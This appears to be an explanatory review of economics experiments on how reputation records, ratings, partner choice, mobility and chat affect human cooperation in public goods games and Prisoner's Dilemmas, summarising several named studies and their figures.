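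Kamei and Putterman also calculated whether giving was profitable. With a marginal return of 0.85, a contributor loses 0.15 on each token she gives and gains 0.85 from each extra token a later partner gives. She therefore recovers this loss if each token she gives attracts at least 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18, extra tokens from later partners. With a return of 0.65, it has to attract at least 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54.

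Among students with full records, an extra token given in the first round brought an estimated 1.9 tokens from later partners when the return was 0.85 and 1.5 when it was 0.65. By the fourth round, an extra token brought 0.57 and 0.52. A selfish student should therefore have stopped giving after round three at the lower return but continued through round seven at the higher one. Actual contributions followed much the same pattern, falling quickly at the lower return and holding up at the higher one until the last few rounds.

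The students played four such games of ten rounds, with new identity numbers and clean records each time. Without records, contributions were lower in later games. With full records, they were higher, so students seem to have learned that a good record earns them more. But with each new game, they also stopped contributing slightly earlier.

Giving in the last round also declined. In the first game, 58 per cent of students with full records and the higher return gave something in the last round. By the end of the fourth game, only 10 to 20 per cent did, depending on the treatment. Kamei and Putterman attribute most of this decline to growing pessimism about partners, since the students had answered control questions and had payoff tables to consult. The conditional cooperators in Trento who became free riders suggest another explanation, that some people lose the wish to match others' contributions,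 but contribution data alone cannot distinguish between the two.

### Finding cooperators and creating them

Suppose 60 people in 100 will cooperate with a cooperative partner and the other 40, the free riders, will cooperate only if it earns them more. With random pairing, the 60 keep meeting free riders, and many of them stop cooperating. If the 60 use records to find one another, cooperation can rise to 60 per cent even if no free rider changes her behaviour. Anything above 60 per cent must come from free riders who cooperate in order to be chosen.

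An experimenter can measure the effects of both sorting and incentives by classifying people before they know that a record will matter, for example with a contribution table or a one-shot sequential Prisoner's Dilemma. This lets her tell cooperators from free riders who imitate them. She then lets some people choose partners and pairs the rest at random. If partner choice works by sorting, the cooperators will end up with one another and the free riders will give as little as free riders in random pairs. If it works through incentives, the free riders will give more than that, at least until the last round.

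Experimenters can also sort people by how much they contribute, with or without telling them. Guido and colleagues describe two experiments that put the four highest contributors of each round in one group, the next four in another, and so on. In the 2007 experiment, by Gunnthorsdottir, Houser and McCabe, subjects did not know the rule, so nobody could give in order to earn a better group. Contributions were still higher than in random groups and fell more slowly. In a 2010 experiment, Gunnthorsdottir and other colleagues announced the rule, and for all 80 rounds contributions stayed close to the highest level that money-maximisers can sustain under it. Sorting can therefore raise contributions even without an incentive to earn a better group, and adding that incentive can raise them much more.

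Competition for partners seems to raise cooperation more than the right to refuse one. Kamei and Putterman report an experiment by Riedl and Ule in which people played 60 Prisoner's Dilemmas with changing partners and saw only each partner's most recent choice. Cooperation averaged about 10 per cent whether people had to accept their partner or could refuse to play. It rose to over 50 per cent when each person had two candidates to choose from. A defector who is refused loses only one round, but people competing for partners have a rival who may look better.

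### Ratings from an unknown source

People usually know much less about a stranger than a full list of past contributions would tell them. Capraro, Giardini and colleagues (2016), in *Partner selection supported by opaque reputation promotes cooperative behavior*, tested star ratings without explaining where the ratings came from. American workers on Mechanical Turk played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which each could keep 10 cents or give it up so that the partner received 20.

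Some participants read that their partner had scored one, three or five stars out of five in an earlier, unspecified test. They cooperated about 29 percentage points less often with a one-star partner than with a three-star, five-star or unrated partner, and cooperation did not differ detectably among those three.

When people could choose their partner, they cared about the difference between good and excellent ratings. In the third study, 75 per cent of those who could pick from five people with different ratings chose the one with five stars. Of these, 63 per cent cooperated, compared with 35 per cent of those who chose someone else. This may be because people who intend to defect care less about who their partner is, although a partner who gives is worth 20 cents to defectors and cooperators alike.

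Ratings are also less objective than a record of contributions. When participants rated a partner's move, cooperators received 4.9 stars on average and defectors 2.1. But defectors gave other defectors 2.8 stars, while cooperators gave them only 1.5, so a three-star rating may come from one defector rating another.

Participants did not cooperate more when they knew their partner would rate them, or when, in the second study, the experimenters promised to use the ratings to pick people for a well-paid task. Cooperation rose only in the third study, where participants played an ordinary game and then a second one in which one person would rate their choice and another would see five people with different ratings and choose one to play with.

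| Participants in the third study | Cooperated in game one | Defected in game one, then cooperated | Cooperated in game one, then defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First partner assigned at random | 55 of 104 | 20 of 49 | 3 of 55 |
| First partner chosen by rating | 69 of 122 | 16 of 53 | 0 of 69 |

The first game measures type because participants played it before they knew anyone would choose among them. The increase came from people who had defected in that game, about a third of whom switched to cooperating, so it is an incentive effect. Sorting cannot have contributed, because the computer still assigned partners at random in the second game.

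The switch was also profitable. If others chose partners as the participants had, someone with five stars had about a 75 per cent chance of being selected, and someone with fewer stars about 6 per cent. Once selected, she could keep her money and earn an average of about 23 cents from a partner who gave 63 per cent of the time. A good rating was therefore worth about 15 cents to someone who planned to defect once selected, while giving cost 10 cents.

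Capraro and colleagues misled their participants. The earlier test did not exist, and nobody chose partners after the second game. They point out that people who suspected this would have reacted less, and that participants may have doubted a five-star rating more than a one-star rating, which could explain why only the bad rating mattered. The third study also lacked a group that played the second game without the prospect of selection, so some of the switching may have come from playing again.

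### Leaving bad company

People can leave partners who have treated them badly even if they have no information about strangers. In *Sustained cooperation by running away from bad behavior*, Efferson, Roca and colleagues (2016) had 66 people in Zurich, in two sessions, play 100 rounds on a computer grid of 144 cells. In each round, players could ask to move to a nearby empty cell before choosing whether to keep an endowment or contribute it. The experimenters doubled each contribution and divided it equally among the contributor and her neighbours in the eight surrounding cells. Players could see how many neighbours they had and their own earnings, but not who had contributed or how people elsewhere behaved.

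Another 66 people formed the control group. In each round the computer placed them at random in the cells that the first group had occupied in that round, so the two treatments had the same neighbourhood sizes and differed only in whether people could choose their location.

Cooperation among those who could move stayed at around 40 per cent from about round 10 to round 90, significantly higher than in the control group. In the second half of the control sessions, people earned 0.28 of an endowment less per round when they cooperated than when they defected. This disadvantage disappeared for those who could move.

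Cooperators and defectors moved about equally often (32 and 30 per cent of the time). People who cooperated in a given round were more likely to have just moved if few of their previous neighbours had cooperated. Defectors' moves had no such pattern, and defectors tended to leave small neighbourhoods, which were slightly more cooperative than large ones.

The movers also behaved like conditional cooperators. Of those who had just cooperated and now asked to leave, 78 per cent planned to cooperate if the move succeeded, but only 48 per cent if they had to stay. Among those who had just defected, the figures were 15 and 11 per cent, so moving made little difference to their plans. This looks like sorting rather than incentives, although Efferson and colleagues did not measure anyone's type beforehand.

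Cooperating was also easier for people with a single neighbour, because a contributor got back half of her doubled endowment and so lost nothing. This was true in both treatments, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

Not knowing where the cooperators were may even have helped, because defectors could not follow them. Guido and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment by Ehrhart and Keser in which people moved freely between groups. Free riders kept entering the cooperative groups, and the cooperators kept leaving to start new ones. Leaving can also protect a defector from retaliation. In an experiment by Boone and Macy, competitive players exploited a partner and then left, while cooperators used the option to leave to build lasting relationships.

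Letting the cooperators help decide who joins solves part of this problem. Ahn, Isaac and Salmon let group members see an applicant's last five contributions and vote on whether to admit her. Contributions were higher than when anyone could join, and applicants who were turned down gave more until a group accepted them. But the groups stayed small, which lowered earnings when a larger group would have produced more for everyone. When members could instead stop people from leaving, cooperation broke down, partly because those who had to stay retaliated by giving less.

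### Mutual choice, with and without a chat room

In *Reciprocity Evolving* (2016), Strømland, Tjøtta and Torsvik had 128 students in Bergen play 30 rounds in pairs drawn from fixed groups of eight, with 20 tokens a round and a marginal return of 0.7. Under partner choice, each student typed the number of the person they wanted, and two people who named each other became a pair. The computer paired everyone else at random. Students knew only how their own past partners had behaved. In half of the groups, all eight members could also chat together for 25 seconds after every round.

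| | Average contribution | Contribution in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 42% | 41% |
| Partner choice | 56% | 42% |
| Random pairs with chat | 70% | 77% |
| Partner choice with chat | about 70% | 69% |

(The last-round figures follow from the study's regression estimates.)

Partner choice led to lasting partnerships. Over the final ten rounds, students who were in a mutually chosen pair in the last round had kept their partner from one round to the next 84 per cent of the time, whereas random pairing would have produced a repeat one time in seven. They also gave about 0.36 tokens more for each token their previous partner had given, compared with 0.06 under random pairing. Much of that difference is expected, because people in random pairs were usually facing somebody new.

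Some of the extra giving was meant to attract partners. In the first round, before anyone had a history, students who could choose partners gave 12 percentage points more than those who could not. In the last round the difference was about 1 point. Imitators would behave this way, but pairs of conditional cooperators should have kept giving to the end, as many people in the American groups did. With four groups in each treatment, the true last-round difference could be 20 points in either direction, and the effect of partner choice on average contributions is borderline significant.

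The effect of chat is clearer and lasted through the final round. When pairs were random, every group with chat gave more than every group without it. Contributions in the chat groups began no higher than in the groups without chat and rose as the conversation went on. About a quarter of the 737 messages in the random pairs urged others to contribute or promised a contribution, while only 6 per cent commented on how people had behaved. Chat seems to have worked by creating commitments, and it did little to expose free riders.

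Adding partner choice to chat made no detectable difference. Strømland and colleagues suggest that groups of eight may be too small for people to need conversation to find a good partner. It is also possible that people gain little from being selective once most of their group is giving.

### Judging a stranger after talking

Conversation could still help people tell who will cooperate. In the best-known test, *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993), small groups of American students talked for up to half an hour and then played one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas with one another, with each student predicting what the others would do.

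About 74 per cent of the choices were cooperative. When students predicted that a partner would cooperate, they were right 81 per cent of the time, and when they predicted defection, they were right 57 per cent of the time. Random guesses of cooperation would have been right 74 per cent of the time and random guesses of defection 26 per cent, so the students predicted better than chance.

Overall, the students were right in about 76 per cent of cases, only slightly better than the 74 per cent they would have achieved by always predicting cooperation. Of every 100 partners, 26 defected. The students spotted about 11 of these and wrongly suspected 8 people who went on to cooperate. If they had refused to play with anyone they suspected, the share of cooperators among their partners would have risen from 74 to 81 per cent, which is a useful gain, but more than half of the defectors would have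 remained.

The Bergen chat groups suggest that talking can produce cooperation as well as reveal it, so correct predictions do not show that people can read character. Two people who reach an understanding will each cooperate and predict that the other will too, and both may be right even if neither could have judged the other without talking.

*Identifying cooperative behavior* (Brosig 2002) classified subjects as cooperative or individualistic before they talked. The cooperative ones were somewhat better at predicting what their partners would do. If this reflects real insight, it gives cooperators an advantage that no price or public record provides. But it could also come from people's tendency to expect others to be like themselves. Where three-quarters of people cooperate, assuming that everyone is like oneself makes a cooperator right three times in four and a defector right once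 in four. An experimenter therefore has to check whether cooperators are also better at spotting defectors.

### Chosen groups and assigned groups

Choosing one's partners does not seem to raise cooperation by itself. Guido and colleagues surveyed 62 papers on group formation and found no difference in cooperation between groups that people formed themselves and groups that experimenters put together. Cooperators were also no more likely to end up with other cooperators when people chose their own groups.

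The statistical comparison uses 12 of the 62 papers, with 1,164 people. Groups contributed 60 per cent of their tokens on average when experimenters formed them and 56 per cent when the members did. After adjusting for similarities between groups in the same session or paper, the estimated difference is close to zero, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. A benefit from free choice as large as the 14 points in Bergen is therefore unlikely, but one of 5 points is quite possible.

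The comparison also provides little evidence about choosing partners by their record. It leaves out two-person games, and therefore most of the experiments on partner choice. Of the seven papers in which people formed their own groups, only the one by Page and colleagues had subjects rank individuals by past contributions. In five of the others, people chose between kinds of group, such as those with or without punishment, or those that did or did not give money to charity.

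Those institutions had large effects. Groups without punishment contributed about 35 percentage points less when their members could have joined a group that had it. Apparent free riders gave much more in self-chosen groups where members could punish them. The average effect across such different arrangements can be close to zero even if some of them work very well.

None of the comparisons includes ordinary random groups, so they cannot show how much either kind of sorting raises cooperation. Both averages are, however, somewhat higher than usual for experiments without sorting.

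The finding about who ends up with whom is weaker still. Most of the 12 papers had not measured types, so Guido and colleagues counted anyone who gave more than half of their tokens in the first round as a cooperator. A selfish person who gave early to be chosen would also be counted. The paper by Page and colleagues had the highest share of cooperators, 89 per cent against an average of 68.5, and its subjects knew that others would rank them by what they gave.

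By this measure, a cooperator had about a 70 per cent chance of being in a group where most members were cooperators, whether the experimenters or the participants had formed it. If groups of four were drawn at random from a population in which 68.5 per cent are cooperators, her chance would be about 76 per cent. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the share of cooperators and the size of groups varied between experiments. But several of the experimenters had deliberately grouped similar people together, and a measure that barely reflects this sorting is unlikely to show a difference between their groups and those that people formed themselves.
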